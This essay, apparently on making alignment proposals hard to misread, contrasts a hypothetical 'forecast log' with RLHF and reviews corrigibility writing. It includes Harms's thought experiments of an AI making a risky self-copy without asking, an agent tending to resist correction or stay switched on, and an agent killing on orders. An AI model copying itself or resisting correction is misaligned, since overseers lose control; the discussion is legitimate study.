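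The experiments used descriptions of people, so applying them to technical ideas is a guess. If the guess is right, denials are risky in alignment proposals, because the names of alignment methods rarely have opposites. A reader can remember "not guilty" as "innocent", but there is no such replacement for "not RLHF", which covers every other method in the field. A reader who remembers one thing about the forecast log a month later may remember that it had something to do with RLHF. A positive description, such as "the verdicts train only the forecaster", gives the reader something to remember in place of the negated word.

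Disclaimers can also make people look for the thing the speaker denies. In *"I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but . . ."*, El-Alayli and colleagues (2008) studied how people judge a speaker who uses phrases like the one in the title. Such disclaimers could backfire and make the speaker seem more arrogant, apparently because listeners then watched for that fault. The study was about judgements of character, not of methods, but readers of a proposal may react similarly. After "this may look like RLHF, but it isn't", they are likely to take the next sentence about human approval as evidence that the method is RLHF, unless that sentence explains the difference.

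An author can use this to choose between denials. A denial is risky when the sentences after it resemble the idea being denied, but much safer if the author explains the resemblance immediately.

### The dispute over Barnett's post

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a claim about the history of alignment research rather than proposing a method. But some of its readers made the kind of mistake that proposal writers fear, and they did so in public, so others can follow what happened.

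Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make researchers at MIRI somewhat more optimistic. His argument distinguishes three achievements: an AI that understands what humans value, a function people can consult that reliably rates how good or bad an outcome is, and an AI that is motivated to bring about good outcomes. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both the function and the motivation to be hard to get. Because GPT-4 gave sensible answers when people asked it moral questions, he argued that the function now looked easier to get than MIRI had thought. He left open how hard the motivation would be.

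Barnett's argument was close to a well-known older one. Critics had often said that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and that language models had proved MIRI wrong. MIRI's researchers had replied many times that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. They were tired of the older argument, and Barnett's had the same conclusion, that MIRI should update because of GPT-4.

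Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered the older argument in the comments on the post. He wrote that anyone who thought they had shown that he once expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start over. Barnett replied that he had never said this and quoted two passages from his post. In one, he agreed that MIRI people had never thought the problem was getting an AI merely to understand human values. In the other, he called the opposite claim a straw man and wrote, "I don't endorse this, and I'm not saying this."

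Both denials were almost certainly in the post when Yudkowsky replied, because Barnett quoted these passages as things he had already written. Barnett added the most prominent denial later, in a note at the start of the post marked "ETA" ("edited to add"). There he tells readers that if they take away only one thing, it should not be that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

A third passage, which may be the most useful, was probably also added later. It says directly that a solution to the specification problem gives you a function that returns the value of any outcome, whereas an AI that merely understands human values might lie to you about them or stay silent. Barnett wrote nearly the same words in a reply to Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher. Bensinger thanked him for a "helpful clarification" and said he now understood better why Barnett thought the distinction important.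 That would be a strange response if the passage had already been in the post, though Bensinger could have overlooked it.

If this reconstruction is right, the post its first readers saw stated and rejected the misreading but did not directly compare it with what Barnett meant. They did have his positive claim, that GPT-4 can show people openly which outcomes are good. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, quoted that claim in the thread and said he had to squint at it. By then, Soares had accepted the denial and apologised for making Barnett repeat himself. But he still only partly understood the argument, and when he tried to restate it, he noticed that one attempt repeated the misreading he had just given up.

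The order of the post can't have helped. Before giving his own argument, Barnett wrote out the older one as a caricature of the debate so far, ending with the demand that MIRI update. Readers from MIRI saw the argument they had been rebutting for years before his first denial that he was making it. The second denial came near the end, in a list of conclusions.

Barnett later complained in a comment that all three of the people he had addressed had misread him, that other users had voted their replies up anyway, and that this made him pessimistic about having a nuanced conversation on the subject. One critic answered that the replies were not so unfair, because Barnett was still attributing to MIRI a belief very close to the one he denied attributing to it, namely that it would be hard to get an AI that both understands human values and answers honestly about them. The critic said MIRI had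 never claimed that either, so the replies applied to Barnett's real argument as well, and it made no sense to blame the readers. But the critic admitted to having missed the part about honest answers on first reading, and couldn't see why it mattered to Barnett.

The replies did attribute to Barnett a view he had rejected in writing. But from a denial, readers learn only which claim to discard, and they must work out for themselves what remains and why it is different. Another commenter found the post almost contradictory at first, because Barnett seemed to deny that MIRI had doubted something and then to say that MIRI should change its mind about it. The commenter resolved this by guessing the missing distinction between a value function hidden somewhere inside an AI and one that people can use from outside. Barnett called the resulting summary reasonably accurate.

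Bensinger still disagreed after he understood the distinction. He said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem, and Barnett disputed this with quotations. But they were now arguing about something Barnett had claimed, and a clarification can't be expected to achieve more than that.

A year later, Barnett stood by the content of the post but said that he had been too careless with his language, and that readers had misinterpreted it "in a predictable direction". He thought more effort would have reduced the misreading but wasn't sure by how much. A reviewer put more of the blame on defensive commenters who attacked claims Barnett had not made, and complained that Yudkowsky had since attached a disclaimer of his own to an old essay. The case shows that clear denials can fail even with expert readers who care about the subject, but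 it doesn't show how well denials work in general. Nobody saw a version of the post without them, which might have misled many more people, and readers who understood the post had less reason to comment.

### A denial for the forecast log

The shortest denial for the forecast log would be this:

"The forecast log is not RLHF."

The denial is true and may satisfy a reader who trusts the author. But the reader has just learned that a model predicts human approval, which sounds like a reward model, and the denial doesn't explain why that impression is wrong. It could mean that the author uses a newer variant of RLHF, or just dislikes the name. A critic could accept the denial and still write that the agent will learn to please its overseers.

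A better version has all the parts of a refutation text:

"The developers use the overseers' verdicts only to train a model that predicts human approval. Neither the verdicts nor the predictions play any part in the agent's training, so the agent does not learn to seek approval as it would in RLHF, where predicted approval becomes the reward that trains the acting model."

The first sentence admits the resemblance, as Sabien recommends, and names the specific false belief. The author can correct "the agent learns to seek approval" because it is a specific claim about the design, whereas "this is just RLHF" can stand for several objections. The correction follows immediately, so the reader has both ideas in mind at once. The third sentence is the one readers most need to remember, because it describes what the developers do and makes sense even to someone who has forgotten the denial.

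This version is more than ten times as long as the bare one but still short enough for an introduction. If space is tight, the author should keep only the third sentence. "The forecast log is not RLHF" is shorter, but it leaves out the fact that makes it true. It would be false to add that the forecast log therefore avoids the problems of RLHF, because overseers can still approve of a harmful action and a company can still select actions by their forecasts.

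The author can then ask new test readers the question about the fifty rejected deletions. If they get it wrong, the denial has failed, even if they can all repeat that the forecast log is not RLHF.

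## Should the author name the nearest older idea, and should the proposal get a new name?

The longer denial for the forecast log named RLHF and gave one difference. An author can go further and compare the proposal with RLHF feature by feature. Readers who know RLHF will make that comparison anyway, from memory and often in a hurry, so the author may as well make it for them accurately. But readers of such a comparison may remember the familiar idea long after they have forgotten how the proposal differs.

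An invented name tells readers almost nothing about a proposal, while a familiar word gives them a rough idea of the subject but may have associations that don't fit the proposal.

### Making the comparison

The author starts by picking the older idea that readers will mistake the proposal for, which may not be the one the author had in mind. If the forecast log grew out of an interest in weather forecasting, the first draft would naturally compare it with weather forecasting, and test readers would still call it RLHF. Test readers' restatements of the proposal are the best guide to which idea the comparison should use.

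The author then acknowledges what the two ideas have in common. In both RLHF and the forecast log, people judge what an AI system has done, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. A critic who notices this similarity is right, and playing it down will make the author look evasive.

Each difference should come as two answers to the same question. "RLHF uses reinforcement learning, whereas the forecast log waits a week" fails this test, because the reader doesn't learn when RLHF collects its judgements or how the forecast log treats the agent's training. The questions in this table have an answer for both:

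| Question | RLHF | Forecast log |
|---|---|---|
| What do people judge? | Usually pairs of outputs | Irreversible actions, a week later |
| What does the second model predict? | Which outputs raters prefer | Whether overseers will approve |
| How does this affect the acting model's training? | Developers train it to score well with the second model | Developers never train it on the forecasts or the verdicts |
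| What changes after overseers reject fifty deletions? | The agent attempts fewer | The forecasts fall, and the agent attempts as many as before |

An author with room for only one row should keep the third, since the fourth follows from it. Filling in the table can also expose gaps, such as the lack of any explanation of what people do when a forecast is low.

The last step is to say which of the known objections to the older idea still apply. The objection that the agent will learn to please its raters doesn't apply to the forecast log, unless the company uses the forecasts to choose between actions, which brings much of the problem back. The objection that people sometimes approve of harmful actions still applies in full. The forecast log also has a drawback that RLHF lacks, because it leaves the agent no better than it was, whereas RLHF makes the acting model better at producing what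 raters want. If the author lists only the objections that fail, as is tempting, well-informed readers will think of the others and wonder why the author didn't.

### Why the question should be the same

Research on how people compare things gives some support to this way of stating differences. The psychologist Dedre Gentner theorizes that people compare two things by lining up their parts, such as a bicycle's wheels with a tricycle's. The number of wheels is an alignable difference because both have wheels. A nonalignable difference is a feature of one thing that has no counterpart in the other.

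In *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, Gentner and Markman (1994) gave 32 students 40 pairs of words. Half of the pairs were similar, such as hotel and motel, and half were dissimilar, such as kitten and newspaper. The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest.

The students found a difference for an average of 11.44 similar pairs but only 5.88 dissimilar ones, even though almost anything true of a kitten is false of a newspaper. Most of the gap came from alignable differences, which averaged 8.97 for similar pairs and 3.88 for dissimilar ones. In a second experiment, each student saw only one kind of pair, in case the similar pairs had simply caught the students' attention in the first. The students with similar pairs still found more differences, 18.42 on average against 13.79.

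Gentner and Markman scored a plain negation, such as "you read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten", as a nonalignable difference. A denial such as "RLHF has a reward, and the forecast log does not" has the same form. They made an exception for absences that people already think of as part of the thing, such as a convertible's missing roof. The third row of the table is meant to give the forecast log's missing reward a similar status by making it the answer to a question about the agent's training.

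Alignable differences may also influence people's verdicts more. Gentner and Markman describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people compared two students. Both students had taken one test, and each had also taken a test that the other had not. People consistently gave more weight to the scores on the shared test. Readers of a proposal may similarly give too little weight to a feature that seems to have no counterpart in the older idea. An author who thinks the week's delay is important should therefore say that raters in RLHF usually judge an output as soon as they see it.

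These experiments don't show that comparisons prevent misclassification. The students already knew what hotels and motels were, and the experimenters had asked them for differences. A reader who mistakes the forecast log for RLHF hasn't been asked to look for differences, which may be why people confuse similar ideas that they could easily tell apart if asked.

### Comparisons that leave errors behind

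The psychologist Rand Spiro and his colleagues became more wary of analogies after seeing medical students pick up lasting errors from helpful ones (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988, *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*). One common analogy compares blood vessels to household plumbing. It works well for resistance, which depends mainly on how wide the pipe is. But blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect how strongly the system opposes blood flow. Students tended to ignore these effects or reinterpret them as changes in the pipe's width, even though their courses had usually covered the full account.

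The students knew that blood vessels are flexible and could have explained how they differ from pipes, but they still reasoned about vessels as if they were rigid pipes. A reader of the forecast log could make the same kind of mistake, agreeing that nobody trains the agent on the verdicts and then worrying that the agent will gradually learn to fool the forecaster. A paraphrase test might miss this mistake, but the question about fifty rejected deletions is more likely to catch it.

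Spiro and colleagues divide such errors into eight kinds. In some, the learner carries over a feature that doesn't apply to the new subject, as when a reader assumes that the agent in the forecast log must have a reward to maximize. In others, the learner misses a feature of the new subject because the familiar idea has no equivalent. For example, a reader who thinks only of RLHF may never ask whether the overseers see the forecast before they give their verdict.

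Even when teachers or textbooks pointed out an analogy's limits, students tended over time to keep the analogy and forget the warning. This is a reason to doubt that readers will long remember the exception in a single sentence of the form "like RLHF, except that...". Spiro and colleagues suggest correcting a vivid analogy with another vivid analogy that is accurate where the first is wrong.

Their main example is muscle. Teachers often compare the tiny arms that pull inside a muscle fibre to the oars of a rowing crew. This describes the arms well, but oars slip through water, while the arms in a muscle attach to something and pull it towards the middle. Spiro and colleagues therefore add a turnbuckle, a device that draws two rods together when turned. To show that a fibre can stretch only so far, they add a children's woven finger trap. The learner keeps all three comparisons and uses each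 for the part it describes accurately.

The forecast log could use a second analogy too. Comparing it to RLHF conveys that a model learns to predict human judgements, but also suggests that the predictions shape the agent. Comparing it to weather forecasting corrects this, because forecasters try to be accurate and their forecasts don't change the weather. But a forecast of approval, unlike a weather forecast, might influence the outcome by swaying an overseer who sees it. The author would have to address this, preferably by stating whether overseers see the forecasts.

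The evidence for this remedy is weak. Spiro and colleagues took their examples from open-ended discussions with students, which can reveal an error but not how many students would have made it without the analogy. They had used their sets of analogies informally, with encouraging results, but had not finished formal tests.

Other psychologists worry less about imperfect analogies. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a lesson that compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, but Gray and Holyoak consider the analogy valuable if the instructor recognizes such shortcomings, because it simplifies the cell and emphasizes the most important relations. The disagreement is partly about the audience. Spiro and colleagues also accept simple analogies for beginners, but worry about advanced students who need to get the details right. People judging an alignment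 proposal are closer to the advanced students, so "a bit like RLHF" would be a poor basis for a technical review, even if it might do for a newspaper article.

### Two hours of comparison

Max Harms's *CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", shows that an author can make many comparisons to other ideas and some readers will still see few of them. In this sequence of posts, Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that developers who insist on building very powerful AI should give it corrigibility as its only goal. He regards obedience, transparency and willingness to shut down as consequences of one simple property. In the introduction, he predicted that many researchers who met the concept would wrongly believe they understood it and were already building it into their systems.

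The older ideas closest to CAST are other people's accounts of corrigibility. Harms reviews them in the fourth part of the sequence, which LessWrong lists as a 127-minute read. He quotes Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others at length, and says where he agrees and disagrees.

Some of the differences take only a sentence each to state. Christiano seems to expect corrigibility to emerge in systems that learn to satisfy people's preferences, while Harms thinks developers must train for it directly. Yudkowsky suggests that people might prefer an agent that passively allows correction, but Harms considers passivity a dead end and wants an agent that actively helps people correct it. MIRI's original paper combined a goal about the state of the world with a second goal about shutting down, while for Harms corrigibility is about the relationship between an agent and its principal,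 the person or group it answers to.

Harms opened the fourth part by saying that he expected over 95% of readers to want less detail than it contained, and he encouraged them to skim it or skip to the next part. When a reader later said it had been helpful, Harms replied that he hadn't been sure anyone would read it.

A long comparison also creates more opportunities to get the older ideas wrong. Harms reviewed a proposal by Elliott Thornley for training agents that won't resist being shut down. Thornley replied that Harms's section on incomplete preferences contained small mistakes that added up to important misunderstandings. Harms conceded some of them. He later summarized what he took to be the central point and asked whether it matched Thornley's view, and Thornley called it a good summary. An author could check a comparison before publication by sending it to the person whose idea it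 describes.

In another exchange, a commenter thought of corrigibility as a modifier that developers could apply to an agent with some other goal, such as making diamonds. Harms showed how his own view differed by asking what such an agent would do with spare resources. In his view, a fully corrigible agent would use them to become easier to correct, for instance by writing about its own possible flaws. The commenter would still call an agent corrigible if it spent them on diamonds, as long as it shut down on request and didn't manipulate anyone. Harms had been using "corrigible" to mean an agent with a particular goal, while the commenter meant an agent under a constraint.

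The comparison couldn't help people who hadn't read it. In a later discussion, a commenter who hadn't read the sequence said they had independently arrived at a fairly similar view, then objected that an AI trained only for corrigibility would sit and do nothing. Someone replied that this didn't sound like what Harms meant, because his corrigible AI would carry out its principal's requests. The commenter read the first two parts, apologized and withdrew the claim. They had assumed the two views were the same because Harms used many of the same keywords, and now realized the views were quite different.

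This account of misclassification comes from the reader, which makes it better evidence than an author's complaint. It also suggests where the comparison should go. The sequence opens with a short overview that states each main claim in one line, including the one about Christiano. The commenter corrected the mistake without the two-hour review, but only after somebody questioned their reading.

Harms and others have since written shorter comparisons. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) spend a few sentences on the alternatives. They write that value-loading, or trying to build human ethics directly into a system, struggles because values are often unspoken and change over time. They add that Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by following written principles, and RLHF both shape a system's surface behaviour without addressing its deeper motivations.

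A few pages later, they propose using RLHF and Constitutional AI to train corrigible models. This is consistent, because CAST is a target and the other two are techniques, as Harms had said in the original sequence. But a reader of the short comparison could easily conclude that CAST is meant to replace RLHF. Comparing what developers train the model towards in each case would have prevented this. RLHF's usual target is outputs that raters prefer, while CAST's is keeping the principal able to correct the model.

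The short version also drops the comparison that some readers need most. Potham and Harms present their work as building on MIRI's original paper, and their main text doesn't mention Christiano. A reader who already knows about corrigibility therefore learns more about how CAST differs from RLHF than about how it differs from earlier ideas of corrigibility.

Rob Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Harms fills that gap in a few sentences. Wiblin explains that earlier researchers wanted to build agents that pursued a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and were also corrigible. He says this is fragile because the useful goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction, so Harms proposes corrigibility as the only goal. The summary covers what the ideas share, how they differ and why the difference matters. A reader's rewrite of the sequence puts the difference in its title, *Corrigibility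 should be an AI's only goal*. Harms told the reader that the rewrite had captured the essence of what he hoped to communicate.

### Old words and new words

Shared vocabulary misled the commenter who mistook CAST for their own view, and the word "corrigibility" has misled readers before. In 2019 a researcher published a mathematical paper about a corrigible agent, using the word for six formal properties, five of them from MIRI's original paper. Two people who had seen the abstract objected that it made very large claims. One explained that they had read the word in its broader, intuitive sense, in which such a proof would be a breakthrough. The researcher had proved something narrower, under stated conditions.

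The author had assumed that people in AI safety would connect the word with MIRI's list of properties, but found that they used it in many different ways. The author gave up on restoring the original meaning and has since tried to avoid the word in technical papers.

Spiro and colleagues saw something similar with medical terms. The "compliance" of a blood vessel is its stretchiness, but some students took the word in its everyday sense and pictured vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying orders from the nervous system. Shared names can also mislead. Because heart muscle and skeletal muscle are both called muscle, students were encouraged to assume that they work alike, although the degree of activation varies in only one of them. Calling the forecasting model a "reward model" would likewise encourage readers to assume that it works like a reward model.

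A name can also commit people to a conclusion. Some pages, probably by Yudkowsky, use "the hard problem of corrigibility" to mean the search for one simple principle behind all corrigible behaviour. Harms objected to the phrase because it implies that finding the principle is hard, which he thought was still an open question.

A new word avoids old associations, but people may still use it to mean different things. MIRI researchers and others have described corrigibility as "anti-natural". One writer used this to mean that a simple ranking of final outcomes can't capture corrigibility. Harms had once understood the term in a similar way, but after a long conversation with Soares he took it to mean that corrigibility conflicts with instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Someone could accept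 one of these claims about corrigibility and reject the other. Harms has since called "anti-natural" a terrible name for the second.

A new name also makes it harder to see how a proposal is related to older ideas. A researcher who sees an unfamiliar term in a list of papers can't tell that ten years of arguments about an older idea may apply to it. That can be convenient for an author whose proposal shares the older idea's faults, so readers have some reason to be suspicious of new names.

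Harms has tried both keeping the old name and using a new one. In the 2024 review, he considered several alternatives to "the hard problem of corrigibility", including "anapartistic reasoning", a term Yudkowsky had used elsewhere, but said he preferred plain "corrigibility". A year later, Potham and Harms used "anapartistic" in an appendix meant to teach the concept to language models. They say models learn unhelpful associations with "corrigibility" during pretraining, such as ethical reasoning and balancing the concerns of many stakeholders. The appendix defines the new term in plain English and gives a long list of example behaviours.

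The paper's title keeps "corrigibility", though. This division seems sensible, because the models get a definition and examples straight away, so an unfamiliar word causes them little trouble. Human researchers may see only the title, and the old word helps them recognize which debate the paper belongs to. "As a Singular Target" signals that something has changed, but the phrase is rather abstract, and a reader who skims the title could still notice only "corrigibility".

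### Can a word be blamed for a misreading?

"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares its idea with older ones and also gives it a new name. It argues that familiar categories such as agent, oracle and tool are a poor fit for language models trained to predict text, and proposes "simulator" instead. On this view, a model can produce the words of many different characters, which janus calls simulacra, and a character's goals need not be the model's.

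The name "simulator" was new for language models, but the word was already familiar from flight simulators, which calculate how an aircraft would move. Training a model to predict text doesn't by itself show that it calculates in similar detail how a person would think or how a scene would develop, though the name makes it easy to infer that it does.

People disagree about whether the word "simulator" was at fault. One critic who reviewed the essay thought its central thesis was wrong and had seen many people draw confident but false conclusions from it. On this account, the readers may have understood janus well enough and been misled by the argument. In janus's own review, janus wrote that the essay mostly said obvious things and that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. If so, those readers got the controversial claims from somewhere else, plausibly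 from the everyday meaning of the word.

An author's claim to have been misunderstood isn't independent evidence. Authors know best what they meant, but they benefit if a criticism turns out to rest on a misreading, and the critic benefits if it doesn't. To test whether the word "simulator" affects how people read the essay, someone could give it to readers with no stake in the dispute, replace the word with "text predictor" in half of the copies, and compare how the two groups restate it. If both groups attributed the same controversial claims to janus, the word would probably not be the reason critics find them there.

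Anthropic instead used an existing word for the document that describes the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. It published the document in 2026 as Claude's constitution, and explains in the text that no existing term was a perfect fit and that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead. The intended sense is closer to what constitutes Claude, as in a person with a strong constitution. This explanation has the main parts of a good denial, but many people will see the phrase "Claude's constitution" in a headline and never read it. Alignment researchers may also associate the name with Constitutional AI and think first of a training method.

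### Naming the forecast log

People often see a proposal's name without its text, so before sending out the draft, the author should show readers only the name and ask what they think the proposal does. Readers who know RLHF would probably take "approval reward forecasting" for a version of it. "RLHF without the RL" makes the relationship clear and is easy to remember, but people may remember only "RLHF".

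"Forecast log" is a better name because it suggests a record of predictions, and people don't usually expect a record to train anything. But it could also suggest that nobody acts on the forecasts, and it doesn't mention human approval, so someone looking for work related to RLHF might overlook it.

A subtitle can state the shared feature and the main difference where even a hurried reader will see them, as in "The forecast log: predicting human approval without training the agent on it". The author can then leave "RLHF" for the introduction, where there is room to explain the comparison.

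## Do worked examples prevent misreading or cause it?

An author can state in a subtitle or table that the developers never train the agent on the forecasts or the verdicts. A worked example shows what follows from that in a particular case, and how much it helps depends on the case. Discriminating examples, in which the new proposal and the nearest older idea give different results, are the most useful for preventing misclassification. If both ideas give the same result, readers can follow the example and still mistake the proposal for the older one. A vivid example can also introduce a new mistake.

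### A rejected deletion

Suppose the agent in the forecast log is about to delete some old backups. The forecasting model gives the deletion a 10% chance of approval. The agent goes ahead, and a week later the overseers disapprove.

The developers score the forecasting model by its squared error, (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the overseers approve and 0 if they don't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Here the error is

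(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

so the forecaster did very well on an action that the overseers disliked. A forecast of 90% would have had an error of 0.81.

This scoring rule also gives the forecaster no reason to predict more approval than it expects. If the true chance of approval is p, the average error of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the error is smallest when q equals p. If a deletion has a true 10% chance of approval, a forecast of 10% has an average error of 0.09, and a forecast of 90% has an average error of 0.73.

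The developers don't train the agent on the verdict, so if it used to delete such backups 30% of the time when it could, it still will. RLHF would change that rate. In the idealised RLHF formula given earlier, suppose the agent can only delete or keep the backups, the learned reward for keeping them is two points higher, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of deletion by e⁻², or about 0.135. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.058, so the agent deletes the backups about 5% of the time. These invented figures represent training on many similar verdicts, since a single one wouldn't have such a large effect.

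A draft needs only the main steps:

"The forecasting model gives a deletion a 10% chance of approval. The agent deletes the files, and a week later the overseers disapprove. The forecast was accurate, with a squared error of 0.01. The developers do not train the agent on the verdict, so it is as likely to delete such files as before. In RLHF, they would train the agent on such verdicts to make similar deletions rarer."

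Some readers will find this alarming because the agent did something people would probably object to and nobody corrected it. The test reader who asked what the forecasts are for noticed the same gap. If the company blocks actions with low forecasts, the author has to say so in the example and admit that the company is now selecting actions by predicted approval.

Authors may prefer a happier case, in which the model predicts a 90% chance of approval, the agent deletes the files and the overseers approve. This case illustrates the forecast log correctly, but it won't correct a reader who thinks the proposal is RLHF. The forecaster's error is again 0.01, but this time the accurate forecast is also a forecast of approval, so the reader can't tell whether the developers reward accurate forecasts or forecasts of approval. The example also ends before the developers use the verdict, and the two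 methods differ in what the developers do with it. It can still show what counts as an irreversible action and how long the overseers wait. To check whether an example distinguishes the proposal from the older idea, the author can remove the proposal's name and ask whether the passage could appear in a paper about that idea.

### Examples added to a definition

Psychologists have tested whether examples help people recognise a concept in new cases, which is close to what a reader does when deciding what kind of proposal they are reading. Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, repeated the main part of a 2015 experiment by Rawson, Thomas and Jacoby. They recruited 170 students who weren't studying psychology and taught them five psychological terms, such as "deindividuation", the loss of a sense of individuality that weakens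 normal restraints on behaviour. One group read each definition six times. The other read it once alone and then five more times, each time with a different example.

Everyone then read 50 short cases and chose which of ten concepts each one illustrated. On the 25 cases that neither group had seen, the students who had studied examples got an average of 14.32 right, compared with 12.21 for those who had read only definitions (d = 0.30). The original experiment had found larger effects, 0.40 and 1.22, in two groups of students. The students with examples also took longer to finish, so part of their advantage may have come from extra study time.

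The two groups did about equally well at picking the right definition for each term, averaging 3.55 and 3.56 out of five. Examples therefore helped people apply the definitions but not recognise them. A reader of the forecast log could likewise repeat that the developers train the forecaster only on accuracy and still misjudge what the system will do.

The benefit was larger for the 25 cases that the example group had studied (d = 0.46). An author who puts the rejected deletion in the draft should therefore test readers on something else, such as an e-mail that the agent sent to a customer and the overseers later disliked. Readers who can answer only the question about backups may just be remembering the text.

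Readers need non-examples as well as examples to see where a concept stops. Non-examples are cases that resemble the concept but fall outside it. Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill showed in 1972 that the selection of examples and non-examples can lead learners to define a concept too broadly, too narrowly or by the wrong feature. Tennyson (1973), in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, taught adverbs to 260 seventh-graders and produced the same three errors, as he had predicted, by varying how difficult the sentences were and how similar their irrelevant features were. In a second experiment he removed the non-examples from the lessons, and the pupils answered the final test at random. Removing them may also have left the pupils with less to study, but random answers are a very poor result for a lesson that still contained correct examples.

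An author could cause all three errors with the forecast log:

| Choice of examples | Likely error |
|---|---|
| No non-examples | Readers count any system that predicts approval, including one that picks the action with the best forecast |
| Only deletions of backups | Readers think the proposal is about managing files |
| A week's delay in every example, and no mention of training | Readers take the delay as the main difference and call the proposal "RLHF with a delay" |

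The best non-example changes only the feature that matters. For the forecast log, the author can describe the same deletion, the same 10% forecast and the same verdict, but have the developers train the agent on the verdict. That system isn't a forecast log, and readers can see that the training is the only difference. A chess program is also a non-example, but a less useful one, because readers wouldn't mistake it for a forecast log.

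### The trouble with a full cup

Some researchers have argued that concrete examples hold learners back. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) describes experiments by Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler, in which undergraduates learned rules for combining three things. The rules work like a three-hour clock, where one hour plus two hours brings you back to zero. Some students learned the rules with meaningless symbols, and others with measuring cups that were one third, two thirds or completely full. All the students then had to apply the rules to a children's game with new objects.

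The students who had learned with symbols did far better at the game than those who had learned with a concrete example. Adding a second or third concrete example didn't help, and neither did explaining how two examples were alike. When the researchers asked 20 students to compare two examples themselves and write down the similarities, a little under half did well at the game and the rest did no better than chance.

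De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, got a similar result with the same game, whose objects are as arbitrary as the symbols. But they also gave a concrete test about slices of pizza, and the students who had learned with cups did better on it, 84% to 73%. Each kind of example prepared students best for problems of the same kind.

Later, Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, looked more closely at the cups. In the original materials, the full cup played the part of zero. One third plus two thirds made a full cup, as everyone expects, but a full cup plus a full cup also made one full cup. Students' everyday knowledge of cups was therefore misleading them about the rules. Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one and presented every task as a children's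 game. The gap on the original test nearly disappeared:

| Experiment | Score after learning with symbols | Score after learning with cups |
|---|---|---|
| Original, United States | 76% | 44% |
| Repeated in Belgium | 75% | 50% |
| Repeated in Switzerland, with an empty cup and a new story | 78% | 73% |

The students with the new cups also learned the rules better, scoring 95% against 70%. Trninic and colleagues changed the cup and the story together, so they can't say which change helped, although they suspect the cup. They also included students who had failed to learn the rules, whom the two earlier studies had left out. They conclude only that concrete examples can help or hinder, depending on their quality and the context.

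An alignment author can make the full-cup mistake by choosing a familiar situation when what readers already know about it contradicts the proposal. For example, calling the overseers' verdict the agent's "performance review" would make the forecast log easy to picture. But employees change their behaviour after a bad review, and the agent in the forecast log doesn't change its behaviour after a bad verdict.

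### Forty stories about Cora

Besides the long comparison with earlier writing, Harms's CAST sequence includes about forty very short stories about a corrigible agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. In one, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. She blows it out because Prince can relight it but can't get the wax back, then tells him what she did. In another, Prince orders her to kill a burglar. She warns him that he can't undo it, suggests disabling the man instead, and obeys when Prince insists. Harms lists that story among the concept's downsides.

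One reader disagreed with much of the sequence but thought this list defined corrigible behaviour better than any other definition they had seen. The commenter who thought of corrigibility as a modifier said the stories explained why each property was useful but not why they all belonged to one concept. This gap is serious because CAST depends on corrigibility being a single property. Readers who see only a collection of good habits have mistaken CAST for the kind of list Harms wanted to replace.

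A third reader said the stories had helped, and then connected the concept with reversibility, which means avoiding actions that nobody can undo. The reader had already been thinking about reversibility in other work, and it does fit the candle and several other stories. Harms answered that reversibility follows from corrigibility, not the other way round, and that the corrigible action in many of the stories is irreversible. The burglar's death is an obvious example. This looks like one of Tennyson's errors, in which a learner mistakes a feature that many of the examples share for the concept itself.

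The layout may have contributed to both readings. Each story has a heading such as "Honesty", "Reversibility" or "Obedience", which encourages people to read the collection as a list of separate virtues. Most of the stories explain Cora's choice in terms of Prince's power to correct her, but the general definition appears only at the beginning, where Harms calls it vague. The students in Micallef and Newton's experiment saw the definition again with every example. Harms could have done something similar by ending each story with the one question Cora is always trying to answer, whether Prince will still be able to fix her mistakes.

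Harms also wrote nine stories about Ink, an agent who resembles Cora but isn't corrigible. Most of them put Ink in situations that Cora never faces. When Ink refuses to kick a puppy, for instance, readers have to work out what Cora would do. The stories about drawing cats make a better pair. Cora draws for hours, then wonders whether Prince meant her to stop sooner and asks him. Ink is told to stay in the room and keep drawing, but follows Prince out to keep him involved. A reader who thinks corrigibility just means keeping a human in the loop would approve of Ink, so this story corrects a likely mistake.

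Harms's clearest discriminating example comes after the stories and uses numbers. He says that perhaps the most common confusion he has seen is between corrigibility and satisfying the principal's true preferences. Suppose an AI could make a superior copy of itself, which its principal would value at 100, but there is a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake worth −100. The AI can't ask anyone, and the opportunity won't come again. The expected value is

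0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

An agent that serves the principal's preferences might therefore make the copy. A corrigible agent would do nothing, unless the principal had already ordered the copy and confirmed they understood the risk. A reader who had treated the two ideas as the same can now see a case where they lead to different actions.

This works only because Harms knows what a corrigible agent would do. He also describes an intruder who forces Prince at gunpoint to order Cora to shut down, so that the intruder can change her to serve him instead. Harms isn't sure what a corrigible agent would do there. Such a case is useful for discussing the limits of a concept, but it can't teach a newcomer the concept.

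### The paperclip factory

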